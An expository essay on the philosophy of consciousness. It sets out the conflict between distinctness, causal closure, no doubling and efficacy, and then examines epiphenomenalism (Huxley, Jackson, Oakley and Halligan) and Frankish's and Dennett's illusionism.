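# Is conscious experience only a passive observer? Illusionism, eliminativism and the defence of qualia

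## What has to be explained and why the claims conflict

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as the hurt of a burn, the look of red or the smell of roasting coffee. Philosophers often say that there is something it is like to have an experience. They disagree widely about how this felt side relates to the brain. Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain produces experience but that experience has no effects, so it accompanies behaviour as a passive observer. Illusionists hold that experiences seem to have felt qualities but have none. Eliminativists would drop the concept of a felt quality, and quietists think the concept has too little content for anyone to affirm or deny that it applies. Many others hold that felt qualities exist and have effects, either because they take them to be physical or because they think non-physical things can affect the physical world.

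When someone touches a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat, a signal reaches the spinal cord, and the arm jerks back. Further signals reach the brain. The person cries out, remembers the stove, avoids it the next day and tells a friend that it hurt. The nervous system does all of this, and a good enough neuroscience could in principle trace how each step leads to the next. The burn also hurts. The pain seems to be a different sort of fact from the jerk, the cry and the memory, and the dispute is largely over whether it is.

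A functional property of a state is defined by the state's causes and effects, without reference to how it feels. For example, tissue damage causes a state that makes a person pull away, cry out and avoid stoves. A creature made of quite different materials could have a state with the same functional property. Qualia, or felt qualities, are the particular ways experiences feel, such as the hurt of a burn, which differs from the sting of a cut.

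The word "qualia" has caused much confusion, and Michael Tye distinguishes four uses of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*. In the broadest, qualia are the qualities people notice when they attend to what an experience is like. In the narrowest, they must also be non-physical, intrinsic (belonging to the experience itself, whatever its relations to other things), impossible to put into words, and known to their owner without any chance of error. Someone who rejects qualia in the narrow sense may still accept that burns hurt. Tye thinks it is difficult to deny that qualia exist in the broad sense, which is the sense that matters for the conflict below.

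### Why the feel looks like something extra

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever underlies pain). Levine argued that before anyone knew about molecules, people understood heat entirely by its causal role, such as expanding the mercury in thermometers, making some gases rise and producing sensations of warmth. Once physics and chemistry show how moving molecules play that role, nothing about heat is left to explain. C-fibre firing likewise explains how pain signals damage and prompts withdrawal. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing explains why it should feel that way rather than some other way. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

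Suppose that aliens with a hydraulic nervous system behave exactly as people in pain do, with valves opening where human fibres fire. Because of the gap, Levine saw no possible evidence that could settle whether the feeling of pain belongs to C-fibre firing alone or to valve-opening as well. But Levine did not conclude that physicalism, the view that everything is physical or made up of the physical, is false. The argument concerns what people can explain and know, and an identity might hold without anyone being able to see why. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, doubts that the trouble even lies in explanation. Chemists accepted that salt is sodium chloride without deriving it from basic physics, and nobody felt that an explanation was missing. On Papineau's account, people feel a gap with pain because they, physicalists included, find the identity very hard to believe.

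The hard problem is explaining why brain processes come with experience at all. David Chalmers contrasted it with the "easy" problems in a 1995 paper, reprinted as Chalmers (2011). The easy problems suit the methods of neuroscience and cognitive science, though they may take a century or two to solve. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the argument that explaining how people discriminate stimuli, access their own states and report them might still leave open why experience accompanies all this. In the stove example, a complete account of the jerk, the memory and the words "it hurt" might not explain the pain itself.

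Two thought experiments go further, because their defenders use them to argue that physicalism is false. One imagines a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person, identical down to the last molecule, that has no experience. It pulls its hand from a hot stove and complains of pain but feels nothing. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* sets out the argument, zombies are conceivable and whatever is conceivable is possible, so zombies are possible. If they are, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience. Many physicalists grant that the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction but deny that this makes zombies possible. Others, including Daniel Dennett, reply that people who think they have conceived of a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly enough.

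The other case is Mary, from a thought experiment the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, it seems plain that she learns what seeing red is like. If she already knew all the physical facts, this must be a fact of some other kind. Some physicalists answer that she gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. A more popular reply is that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the knowledge argument illustrates this with John, who has forgotten his own name. John may know that John is in Amsterdam and still not know "I am in Amsterdam", though there is arguably only one fact to know. Jackson later gave up the argument and now defends physicalism, according to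 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Someone who concludes from the explanatory gap and the zombie and Mary arguments that felt qualities are something over and above the physical faces a problem with the stove example. The problem comes from four claims, each of which is plausible.

1. *Distinctness.* Experiences have felt qualities, and these are neither physical nor functional properties.
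2. *Closure.* Every bodily movement, speech included, has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough by itself to bring the movement about.
3. *No doubling.* Movements do not in general have a second cause working alongside a sufficient one.
4. *Efficacy.* Felt qualities cause some of what people do and say.

The thought experiments support distinctness. Efficacy is common sense, as when people say "that hurts" because it hurts. Closure, the causal closure of the physical, is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and here it applies to the body. It is an empirical claim that scientists accepted late. Papineau writes that from Newton until the twentieth century, physicists were open to the idea that vital and even mental forces could move matter. The mainstream view changed around the middle of the twentieth century, because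 a detailed understanding of how neurons work electrically and chemically left no place for a separate mental force.

The better argument for Closure is that physicists have explained a great many events without ever needing an irreducibly mental cause. People sometimes rely on the conservation of energy instead, but that gives weaker support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) points out, conservation laws do not determine what kinds of energy there are, and a soul might act by redistributing the brain's energy without adding any. Some philosophers still resist Closure. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that we should give it up if it threatens everyday explanations that cite people's minds, and Henry Stapp finds gaps in modern physics that the mental might fill.

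No doubling is based on the idea that double causation is very rare. It can happen, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a shot that would have killed alone. But if a brain process and a separate feeling were each enough to cause the same muscle movements every time someone winced or spoke, the coincidence would be enormous.

According to Efficacy, the hurt of the burn causes the person to say "that hurts". Saying it is a movement of the throat and tongue, so by Closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably activity in the brain and the nerves leading out of it. By Distinctness, the hurt is neither that activity nor any physical or functional property of it. The words therefore have a sufficient physical cause and a second cause, the hurt. The same reasoning applies to every movement that a feeling helps to bring about, so all such movements are doubly caused in this way,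 which contradicts No doubling.

Closure makes it hard to place the hurt in the middle of the chain, with brain activity causing the hurt and the hurt causing the words. Some physical event is enough to move the tongue, an earlier physical event is enough to produce that one, and so on back to the stove, which leaves no gap for the feeling to fill. Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, a chapter of *Mental Causation*, is more cautious here than many and says that claims of this kind are inconsistent "or at least in tension". Kroedel's version uses a weaker form of Closure and has to assume that a physical cause occurs at the same time as the mental one, an assumption few people who accept Closure would reject.

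### What each position gives up

Epiphenomenalists give up Efficacy. They hold that the brain produces real pain, but that a person in pain would have said "that hurts" even without feeling it. Interactionist dualists, who follow Descartes in holding that a non-physical mind moves the body, give up Closure. They must expect a complete neuroscience to reveal places in the brain where physical causes are not sufficient to produce what happens.

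Physicalist realists and illusionists both reject Distinctness, but they reject different halves of it. Physicalist realists hold that experiences do have felt qualities and that these are physical properties. On their view the hurt and the relevant brain activity are one thing, so the hurt can cause the cry without being a second cause alongside that activity. Illusionists deny that there are any felt qualities. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares the options with three reactions to apparent psychokinesis, the moving of objects by thought alone. One could accept it and revise physics, accept it and explain it by known forces, or deny that it happens and work out how the trick is done. Illusionists take the third approach to felt qualities. They say that introspection misrepresents certain physical properties of brain states, which Frankish calls quasi-phenomenal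 properties, as felt qualities. Frankish distinguishes this from a weaker view, on which felt qualities are real but people are wrong to think them private or beyond description. The weaker view is a form of physicalist realism, and "illusionism" without qualification means the strong view.

Strictly, illusionists must drop Efficacy too, since what does not exist causes nothing. This can make them sound like epiphenomenalists, but the two views are nearly opposites. Epiphenomenalists think the felt hurt is real but causes nothing, whereas illusionists think brain states do all the causing and there is no felt hurt over and above them. Eliminativists also reject Distinctness, because they think the concept of qualia picks out nothing or is of no use to science. Quietists decline to choose among the claims, because they think Distinctness has no clear content for the others to contradict.

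A further group gives up No doubling, or the reasoning that leads to it. Kroedel argues that in a genuine case of doubling, such as the firing squad, either cause would have been enough without the other. Take a headache, the nerve activity underlying it, and a hand that reaches for an aspirin. Without that activity, the headache would have needed some other basis in the brain, perhaps implanted fibres of another type, which might not have connected properly to the hand. The hand might then not have moved, so the firing squad is a bad model for this case. This reply suits physicalists who think that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but necessarily follow from them. Kroedel extends it to dualists, provided they treat the laws linking brain and experience as specially strong. On the dualist version, though, the nerve activity would still have moved the hand without the headache,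 so an opponent can fairly ask what the headache contributed.

### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers survey of October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, mostly in English-speaking countries, 1,785 completed it. The shares below count everyone who accepted or leaned toward an answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so a row may add up to more than 100%.

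| Question | Share accepting or leaning toward each answer |
|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Consciousness | functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Zombies | conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |
| Is there a hard problem? | yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |

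Functionalism takes mental states to be functional states, the identity theory takes them to be brain states, and panpsychism takes consciousness to be a basic and widespread feature of matter. These options do not exactly match the positions above. Physicalist realists would mostly have chosen functionalism or the identity theory, which together drew at most 46%, but some illusionists are also functionalists. Eliminativism is the closest option to illusionism, but Frankish thinks the label is misleading, so the 4.5% who chose it is a poor estimate of how many illusionists there are. The 22% who chose dualism include both epiphenomenalists and interactionists, and no survey question separates them. Quietists are even harder to identify. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021) notes that the "other" answers on the mind include philosophers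 who were undecided or held an alternative view, as well as those who thought the question too unclear.

If 62% of respondents accept that there is a hard problem and only 48% don't call themselves physicalists, then a fair number of physicalists must accept it too. They think the hurt of the burn needs a special explanation but is still physical. The comparison is rough, because about a thousand philosophers answered the question on the hard problem, fewer than answered the one on physicalism.

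## The view that experience is a passive observer with no effects

Epiphenomenalism, the view that gives up Efficacy, has had serious defenders for a century and a half, though philosophers accuse one another of it more often than they defend it. The name comes from medicine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, late nineteenth-century doctors used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it, and the philosopher and psychologist William James seems to have introduced "epiphenomenalism" in 1890.

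### Huxley's conscious automata

Descartes held that animals are machines that feel nothing. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley (1874) agreed that they are machines but thought they probably feel. Other animals have a less developed version of the part of the brain that consciousness seems to depend on, so he thought it unlikely that consciousness had appeared suddenly in humans. He looked for evidence that animals' feelings have any effect and found none. A frog that has lost the front of its brain, and with it (Huxley supposed) its consciousness, hops and swims as well as before.

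The human case was a French soldier with a head wound who fell into trances. In one of them he wrote a letter on a stack of ten sheets while an experimenter kept pulling away the top sheet. He signed the fifth sheet, looked up to the top of that otherwise blank page and went through the motions of rereading the letter, adding corrections where the missing words would have been.

Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing the machinery. He thought the same held for people, whom he called "conscious automata". On his account the feeling of willing an act is only a sign, in consciousness, of the brain state that produces the act. (A real whistle uses up steam and can startle a horse. Later epiphenomenalists usually mean something stricter, that feelings have no physical effects of any kind.)

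The frog and the soldier don't fully support this view. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the soldier was unconscious. Even if he was unconscious, the case shows only that some skilled behaviour can go on without consciousness. Consciousness might still contribute to behaviour when it is present.

Huxley also applied his test for causation inconsistently. To convince readers that the brain causes feelings, he invited them to stick a pin in themselves, since nerve activity comes immediately before the pain. By that test, a decision to lift an arm should also count as a cause of the arm's rising. To accept the first case and reject the second, Huxley needed a further reason to think that physical causes fully account for movement.

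### Why a sceptic ends up here

Closure is that further reason, and it makes a much stronger case than the frog does. A sceptic may expect neuroscientists to eventually explain every movement people make and every word they say, including everything they say about their feelings. But when the same sceptic touches a hot stove, they cannot take seriously the suggestion that nothing really hurts.

The explanatory gap and the case of Mary have persuaded the sceptic that the hurt is more than brain activity, but Closure and No doubling imply that it has no effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out, if a sufficient physical cause is always present, nobody could ever have a reason to add a mental one. The resulting view is called epiphenomenalism. William Robinson (2003) opens *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally* by quoting Anthony Rudd's remark that it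 is "characteristically a theory of last resort".

None of this supports Distinctness itself. The argument assumes that felt qualities are non-physical and concerns only what effects they have. Anyone who doubts that Mary learns what she is supposed to learn can reject that assumption.

### Jackson's defence and change of mind

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Frank Jackson (1982) used the case of Mary to argue for non-physical qualia, then responded to the objection that they would have no causal role. He claimed only that whether a mental state has its felt quality makes no difference to anything physical. He allowed that the state itself might still have effects, and that the quality might affect other mental states.

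Jackson argued that pain might not cause the behaviour it so obviously seems to cause, such as pulling away from a hot stove, because one brain event might produce both the hurt and the cry. He compared this to a Western in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist repeatedly crosses the screen and the image of John Wayne's head then moves the same way. Neither image moves the other, since the projector and the film produce both. The stove example gives Jackson a little support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in such cases the hand comes away before the person feels any pain, so pain is not necessary for withdrawal.

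Others objected that natural selection favours traits that help survival, and qualia with no effects could not have helped. Jackson replied with the example of a polar bear's coat. Its weight slows the bear down, but a warm coat had to be heavy, and the benefit of warmth was greater than the harm. Qualia could likewise be by-products of useful brain processes.

If feelings cause no behaviour, it is also hard to see how behaviour can show that other people have them. Jackson pointed out that reading in *The Times* that Spurs (a London football club) won is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* reported the win too. Neither paper copies the other, but the match led to both reports. Similarly, an epiphenomenalist can infer from a cry the brain state that caused it, and from that brain state the pain it also causes.

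Jackson accepted that nobody understands how qualia fit into the scientific picture, and he expected this. He argued that evolution equipped people to understand what matters for survival, and qualia don't matter for survival because they have no effects. He imagined intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor whose sciences work well within their narrow world. Some of their philosophers are sure that these sciences can describe everything. The analogy makes the mystery of qualia less surprising, but it gives no reason to believe in them, and the same argument would equally defend any proposed entity that has no effects.

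By 1998 Jackson had changed his mind. He explains in *Postscript on Qualia* that he did so because knowledge of experience has causes. When Mary sees red, the event leaves a memory trace, which sustains her knowledge of what red is like when she is no longer seeing it. If epiphenomenalism is true, everything that led to that trace was physical. Jackson adds a rule of thumb that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what is needed to best explain how they formed them. Since Mary's opinions would have only physical causes, she should not conclude that she has learned about something non-physical.

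The newspaper analogy no longer helped either. Readers can infer one newspaper's report from another's only because newspapers have affected them in the past and they have learned how reports come about. Epiphenomenalists hold that no quale has ever affected a brain, so nobody could have learned in the same way which qualia go with which brain states.

Jackson still had to explain why Mary seems to learn something more than physical facts. We usually have to gather information from many places to find out what role a thing plays, such as whether a drug slows a disease. Jackson now thinks that sensory experience gives us this kind of information all at once, so we mistake it for information about a simple inner quality. Howard Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, thinks Jackson was wrong to give up the argument from Mary's case, because it leads to epiphenomenalism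 only if we also accept Closure, which Robinson sees no obligation to do.

William Robinson has instead extended the view. In the *Précis of William S. Robinson's Epiphenomenal Mind*, which summarises his 2019 book, he argues that sensations, beliefs and pleasure all depend on the brain but have no effect on it or on behaviour, for different reasons in each case. In *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, Marcus Damm Strøm-Hansen (2021) defends Robinson's answer to the charge that epiphenomenalists could not know their own experiences.

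### Oakley and Halligan's rainbow

In *Chasing the Rainbow*, the psychologists Oakley and Halligan (2017) develop this view into a theory of how the mind is organised. They divide what people ordinarily call consciousness into its contents, such as thoughts, perceptions, intentions and memories, and the experience of having them. They call the contents the "personal narrative" and the experience "personal awareness".

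In Oakley and Halligan's theory, non-conscious brain systems do all the mental work and people receive only the results. When someone tries to recall their mother's maiden name, the name just comes to them, and the children's author Enid Blyton described waiting at the typewriter until a first sentence came. Oakley and Halligan also rely on experiments about the timing of decisions and on patients who respond to things they report not seeing.

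Oakley and Halligan propose that a set of systems, the Central Executive Structure, selects from these results the ones most relevant to what the person is doing. It leaves out most of what the brain does, including controlling breathing and turning sounds into words. The selected results then go into a running account centred on a self, a step they call internal broadcasting. The executive places an intention to act close in time to each movement, so that the person appears in the account as the one who acted. It also adjusts the account for consistency and stores parts of it in autobiographical memory, where they help guide later action.

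Personal awareness accompanies this narrative as a rainbow accompanies sunlight passing through rain. The rainbow is real but has no influence on the weather, and awareness likewise has no influence on the narrative or the systems that produce it.

People then share parts of the narrative through speech, gesture, writing and art, and some of it ends up in books and customs that strangers can use. What others say and write feeds back into each person's non-conscious systems. For example, someone who has burned a hand can warn a friend, who can then predict that this person will avoid the stove. Oakley and Halligan think that evolution favoured the capacity to share the narrative because sharing lets people predict one another, pool knowledge and correct one another's mistakes. On their view, awareness itself has no evolutionary purpose, just as an eclipse has none. They take the existence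 of awareness as given and leave the question of why it exists to neuroscience and information theory.

Their evidence bears mainly on where mental contents come from, not on whether awareness has effects. Non-conscious processes might produce an experience that then has effects of its own, just as a battery and coil produce a spark that then lights the fuel. Oakley and Halligan's personal narrative is itself a product of non-conscious processes, and it shapes memory and speech. They conclude that awareness has no effects only because they hold that it is "qualitatively distinct and separate" from the narrative. That claim is close to Distinctness, and no experiment on the timing of decisions establishes it.

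Halligan and Oakley's (2021) restatement, *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, assumes that awareness does not come from an immaterial substance, that neural processes cause it, and that it neither generates nor controls anything psychological. These assumptions fit together if awareness is a non-physical property of a physical brain, as Jackson once supposed qualia to be. But the paper also compares awareness to digestion, which is nothing separate from the workings of the gut and has the effect of breaking down food. If awareness is related to the brain in that way, it has effects too, so the comparison suits a physicalist realist better than an epiphenomenalist.

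### A narrative without awareness and a rainbow without viewers

Tim Meese (2018), in *The How and Why of Consciousness?*, welcomes Oakley and Halligan's claim that consciousness does not control behaviour but objects that their theory does not need consciousness. An engineer could program a machine to store a few of its internal operations in memory and call the stored part a personal narrative, without showing that the machine was aware. Oakley and Halligan can answer that they never offered to explain awareness. Even so, everything they say about selection, broadcasting and sharing would be equally true of zombies. Their claim that experience accompanies these processes without affecting them is an addition to the model, and the model's success in explaining behaviour is no evidence for it. Meese also makes the familiar objection that people talk about consciousness, which suggests that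 it affects them.

Meese thinks that only a conscious being could have the delusion of free will, and that this delusion makes social life possible because people tolerate one another's oddities more easily when they put them down to personal choice. But an engineer could also program Meese's machine to record that its choices were free and to treat other machines as if theirs were too. If a conscious feeling of freedom adds some further benefit, then the feeling affects behaviour, and if it adds none, the evolutionary question has no answer.

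Philip Clapson (2018), in a commentary on *Chasing the Rainbow*, accuses Oakley and Halligan of letting consciousness back in as a cause. Oakley and Halligan write that humans feel compelled to explain awareness by giving it a purpose. If that feeling leads people to produce the explanations, then it has effects. This looks like a slip of wording, which they could fix by saying that brain processes produce the explanations and the feeling of compulsion accompanies them.

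Clapson's objection to the rainbow analogy is harder to answer. A rainbow appears to a viewer, but nobody views consciousness from outside, so comparing awareness to a rainbow suggests a second awareness to which the first appears. Clapson would drop consciousness altogether in favour of what he calls brain-sign, a physical signal that lets brains coordinate. When one person hands another a cup of coffee, each brain generates a sign that points to the cup, and this sign has a biological function, as an alarm call does.

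### Why harmful things hurt

William James raised an evolutionary objection in *Are We Automata?* (1879). He was attacking the view that, as he described it, feeling affects the nerves no more than a shadow affects the steps of the traveller it accompanies. Being burned damages the body and feels bad, while eating sustains it and usually feels good. If feelings do nothing, natural selection could not have produced this match, because people who loved the feeling of being burned but still pulled their hands away would have survived just as well as everyone else. The polar bear example helps explain why there are any feelings, but not why the pleasant ones go with useful things.

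In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the epiphenomenalist replies by separating two kinds of brain event. Events in sensory systems cause sensations, such as sweetness or warmth. Events in a reward system make an animal continue or repeat what it was doing, or stop and avoid it. "Pleasure" is the name for whatever experience results from the events that encourage repetition. Natural selection favours brains in which useful stimuli set off these events, so useful things bring pleasure.

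This explains why sugar and pleasure go together only if the events that encourage repetition cause good feelings. But someone can repeat James's question and ask why they do so. In a world where those events caused agony, "pleasure" would mean that agony under the proposed definition, and people would eagerly pursue it.

Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett develop this into a general puzzle in *Psychophysical Harmony*, their term for the fortunate match of experiences with brain states and behaviour. They ask readers to imagine laws of nature that swap pleasure and pain but leave every physical fact unchanged. People would cower from delightful experiences and happily inflict pain on those they love. Evolution acts on creatures and cannot change the laws that link brain states to feelings. Biologists can explain why injury hurts only by assuming that pain goes with avoidance. The match extends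 beyond pleasure and pain. When the brain readies a hand to grasp a ball, the ball looks round, though the laws might have paired that brain state with an experience of a triangle or of random static. People's reports also match their experiences, as when someone in pain says so.

One reply is that pain is bad only because of the role it plays. If that role includes a felt dislike, Cutter and Crummett ask why felt dislike goes with avoidance, which raises the same puzzle again. If the role consists only of links to behaviour and physical stimuli, then nothing bad would be happening to a disembodied mind with exactly the experience of a torture victim, which they find incredible. Someone who thinks pain is a functional state will deny that such a mind is possible, so the objection depends largely on whether imagining something is good evidence that it is possible, as the zombie argument did.

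Cutter and Crummett take harmony as evidence for God, though they allow that it may equally support other views on which the universe is directed towards value. They also argue that it is a problem for physicalists and interactionists. If so, epiphenomenalists are not the only ones who have to explain it, but they seem the worst placed to do so. An interactionist can at least propose that people avoid painful things because of how pain feels, and a physicalist realist can say that the pain and the state that causes avoidance are the same thing. The epiphenomenalist has to accept a basic law that pairs pain with avoidance but could as easily have paired bliss with it.

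### Clark's case against the inner observer

The phrase "passive observer" suggests that someone is watching. Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century naturalist whom Huxley quotes at length, pictured the soul as a "mere spectator" of the body's movements, which it believes it authors. Thomas Clark (2005), in *Killing the Observer*, argues that there is no such spectator, because people observe the world but never their experiences.

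On Clark's account, when a person sees a blue chair, the brain builds a representation of the chair from the light that reaches the eye. The brain doesn't represent how it codes colours, because it has no need to. Blue therefore seems simple and impossible to describe, and it seems that some other look could have done the same job. A person can see the chair from another side but can't do the same with the look of blue. Clark concludes that people are partly made up of their experiences and are not in a position to look at them.

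Clark also explains why people seem to observe their own experience. To get by, an organism needs a model of the world with itself in it, and in that model the world appears to a self. Some people, Clark included, feel this self as a point somewhere behind the eyes. The feeling is useful and represents something true, since the organism does observe its surroundings. People go wrong when they learn that they know the world through experience and then imagine that the experience also appears to this self.

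An epiphenomenalist can accept all of this, including that nobody watches the pain, and still hold that the pain has no effects. Clark's argument against this view depends on his provisional starting hypothesis that felt qualities are information about the world and the body that the brain uses to guide behaviour. If he is right, the hurt of the burn helps keep the hand off the stove the next day, and the burn involves no further hurt for the epiphenomenalist to call inert.

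## The illusionist view that felt qualities only seem to exist

Clark holds that the hurt of the burn is real and has effects. Illusionists think that brain states produce all of those effects and that nobody has felt qualities at all. On their view, a burned person is in a state that introspection, the capacity to notice one's own mental states, wrongly represents as having a feel. Frankish proposed the name "illusionism" in 2016, though Dennett had defended a version of the view since the 1980s.

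### Why Frankish rejects both kinds of realism

Frankish compares illusionists to someone who sees a performer apparently slide a cup across a table by thought alone and looks for the thread. Illusionists agree with what Frankish calls radical realists, such as dualists and those who hope for new physics, that felt qualities would defy physical explanation if they existed. They also agree with physicalist realists that minds give scientists no reason to overhaul physics. Anyone who holds both views has to conclude that felt qualities don't exist and then explain why nearly everyone believes in them.

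Frankish objects to radical realism partly on methodological grounds. Scientists should not make drastic changes where modest ones will do, and here the pressure for drastic change comes from a single source, introspection, which is peculiar to creatures like us. His objection to physicalist realism relies on quasi-phenomenal properties, the physical properties that introspection misrepresents as felt ones. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever feature of the brain's visual states causes the introspective impression of a red feel. It might be a mixture of features with little else in common.

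Weak illusionists think that the properties introspection detects really are felt. They must therefore explain what being felt involves beyond causing the impression of a felt quality. Frankish doubts that anyone can do so while leaving the felt quality open to physical explanation.

Frankish thinks many physicalist theories already explain why experiences seem to have felt qualities, rather than explaining the qualities themselves. On one such theory, a sensory state is conscious when the brain perceives it internally. Frankish grants that this inner perception might well lead people to judge that their experiences have an intrinsic quality. But that explains only the judgement, which is all an illusionist needs to explain. He concedes that this argument applies only to physicalists who promise to close the explanatory gap, and not to those who are content to leave it open, as Levine was.

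### What illusionists accept

In an interview published as *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová, 2022), Frankish says that people's lives are full of conscious experiences, such as tasting food and feeling pain, and that these affect them powerfully. He rejects the theory that these experiences consist of awareness of private mental qualities. On his account, children first think that the blue belongs to the sky, and they come to think it is in the mind later, after noticing that they can also see blue in dreams. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, contrasts his view with the more thorough eliminativism of Paul and Patricia Churchland, and says that Frankish gives up only a "philosophical gloss" on experience.

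Illusionists can still talk about how things feel. Frankish compares such talk to a theatregoer's remark that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. There was no anguish on the stage, and the actor's gestures were not heart-breaking in themselves, but the remark makes sense because it is about the fiction. Frankish thinks most people are like theatregoers who take the action for real.

Zombies are a harder case for Frankish. He admits that illusionists must say people are zombies in the technical sense of lacking felt qualities. But he rejects the usual picture of a zombie as having no inner life. On his view, having an inner life means being aware of one's own states through introspective mechanisms, which a physical duplicate of a person would also have. Critics can fairly reply that this changes the subject, since philosophers invented zombies to have all of our self-monitoring but no feeling.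 Frankish answers that someone who knew every detail of that self-monitoring could not clearly imagine it going on without an inner life, though he admits that illusionists have yet to show how this could be so.

### Why an anomaly might be evidence of illusion

One argument for illusionism is that physical causes would lead people to believe in felt qualities whether or not any existed. Frankish's second argument starts from how odd these qualities are, and does not need the premise that they would be non-physical.

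Frankish argues that, in general, when something resists physical explanation or shows up from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory. If a cup seemed to float only when seen from the front row, for example, people sitting there should suspect an illusion created by the angle. Felt qualities meet both conditions, since nobody can derive them from facts about the brain and a surgeon who opens a skull sees only neurons. Frankish concludes that the considerations dualists rely on, such as the explanatory gap and the case of Mary, support illusionism at least as well as dualism.

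This inference works only if people could be wrong about their own experience, and Frankish argues that they could. People can notice a felt quality, remember it, report it or dread its return only if their brains represent it, and any representation can be false. People cannot use introspection to check introspection. They can use a ruler to check whether two lines that look unequal really are, but they have no similar way to check a pain.

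Chalmers objects that people know their felt qualities by acquaintance, a direct awareness that involves no representation and so leaves no room for error. Frankish replies that a person still has to represent a quality to think or talk about it, so the certainty could not extend to those thoughts or words. He adds that acquaintance fits badly with the idea that the subject is a physical organism, whose parts get information through signals.

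A physicalist realist can resist this argument without appealing to acquaintance. If pain is a brain process that introspection describes very incompletely, we would expect it to look mysterious from the inside and like neurons from the outside. The apparent anomaly then shows that introspection leaves a lot out, which is compatible with pain really hurting. To rule out this reply, Frankish has to return to his claim that weak illusionism is unstable.

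The front-row comparison also has a weakness. If felt qualities were real and private, they too would show up from only one perspective, so that fact alone cannot settle the matter. People suspect a trick with the cup because they know about threads, and nobody has yet found the thread for consciousness. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to critics, Frankish treats it as an open question whether felt qualities are real and defends illusionism as a research programme. How strong his argument is depends largely on whether that programme can explain the trick. (A separate objection, that the illusion of pain would itself have to be felt, would defeat the programme before it started.)

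### What the brain gets wrong

Frankish uses the term "illusion problem" for the task of explaining why felt qualities seem to exist. An explanation that gives introspective states felt qualities of their own would be circular, so illusionists have to define an illusion by its effects. In the interview with Sklutová, Frankish says that being under the illusion of perceiving something means undergoing all the psychological effects that really perceiving it would have, including beliefs, emotions and memories.

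Dennett (2015) begins *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* by noting that the eyes turn light into trains of nerve impulses, and that nothing later in the process turns the impulses back into colour. He imagines showing a film to hunter-gatherers who have never seen one. They could hold up the strip and find little coloured pictures on it, but a DVD would baffle them because it has no colours on it. Dennett thinks that people who insist on qualia make the same mistake as someone who insists that the disc must have colours on it.

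If you stare at an American flag printed in complementary colours and then look away, you seem to see a red stripe. According to Dennett, there is no red stripe in the room or in the head, and the seeming is only the brain's judgement that there is one. He also discusses colour phi, an effect in which a red disc flashes on the left and then a green one flashes on the right. People see a single disc that moves across and turns green halfway. The brain could not have known about the green disc in advance, so it must have filled in the change afterwards. This shows that a judgement can shape how things seem, but a realist about qualia can still suppose that the late judgement produces a late experience.

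Dennett uses the cuteness of babies to explain why the world seems to contain such qualities. The sight of a baby triggers urges to cuddle and protect it, and the brain comes to expect these urges. When they occur as expected, the brain takes this as confirmation that the baby has a property, cuteness, that caused them. Dennett thinks colours work in a similar way. He imagines a Mr Clapgras, who wakes up able to name and sort colours correctly but with all his emotional reactions to them reversed. Food looks so disgusting to him that he has to eat blindfolded. Dennett infers that colours set up many expectations that people notice only when those expectations are not met.

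In Dennett's best-known analogy, consciousness is like the "user illusion" of a computer desktop, whose icons let people manage files without knowing anything about the circuits. He thinks much of the illusion's simplicity comes from low resolution. If sight were as coarse as smell, a passing bird would make the whole sky "go all birdish", and we would find birdishness impossible to describe. He also speculates that some of the simplicity arose because people have always had to explain their minds to each other, which would have kept the vocabulary for doing so simple. By contrast, the language of Rossel Island, near New Guinea, has ninety distinct speech sounds and thousands of verb forms, perhaps because outsiders have rarely had to learn it.

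Dennett's desktop analogy supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Scientific American's *An Epitaph for Daniel Dennett, Philosopher of Consciousness* objects that an illusion is a false perception, whereas scientists routinely accept simplified representations of hidden complexity. A folder icon corresponds to a real file, so if felt qualities are like icons, something real seems to correspond to them too, as weak illusionists say. To support the strong view, Dennett needs his claim that nothing in the brain or the world is red in the way the stripe seems to be.

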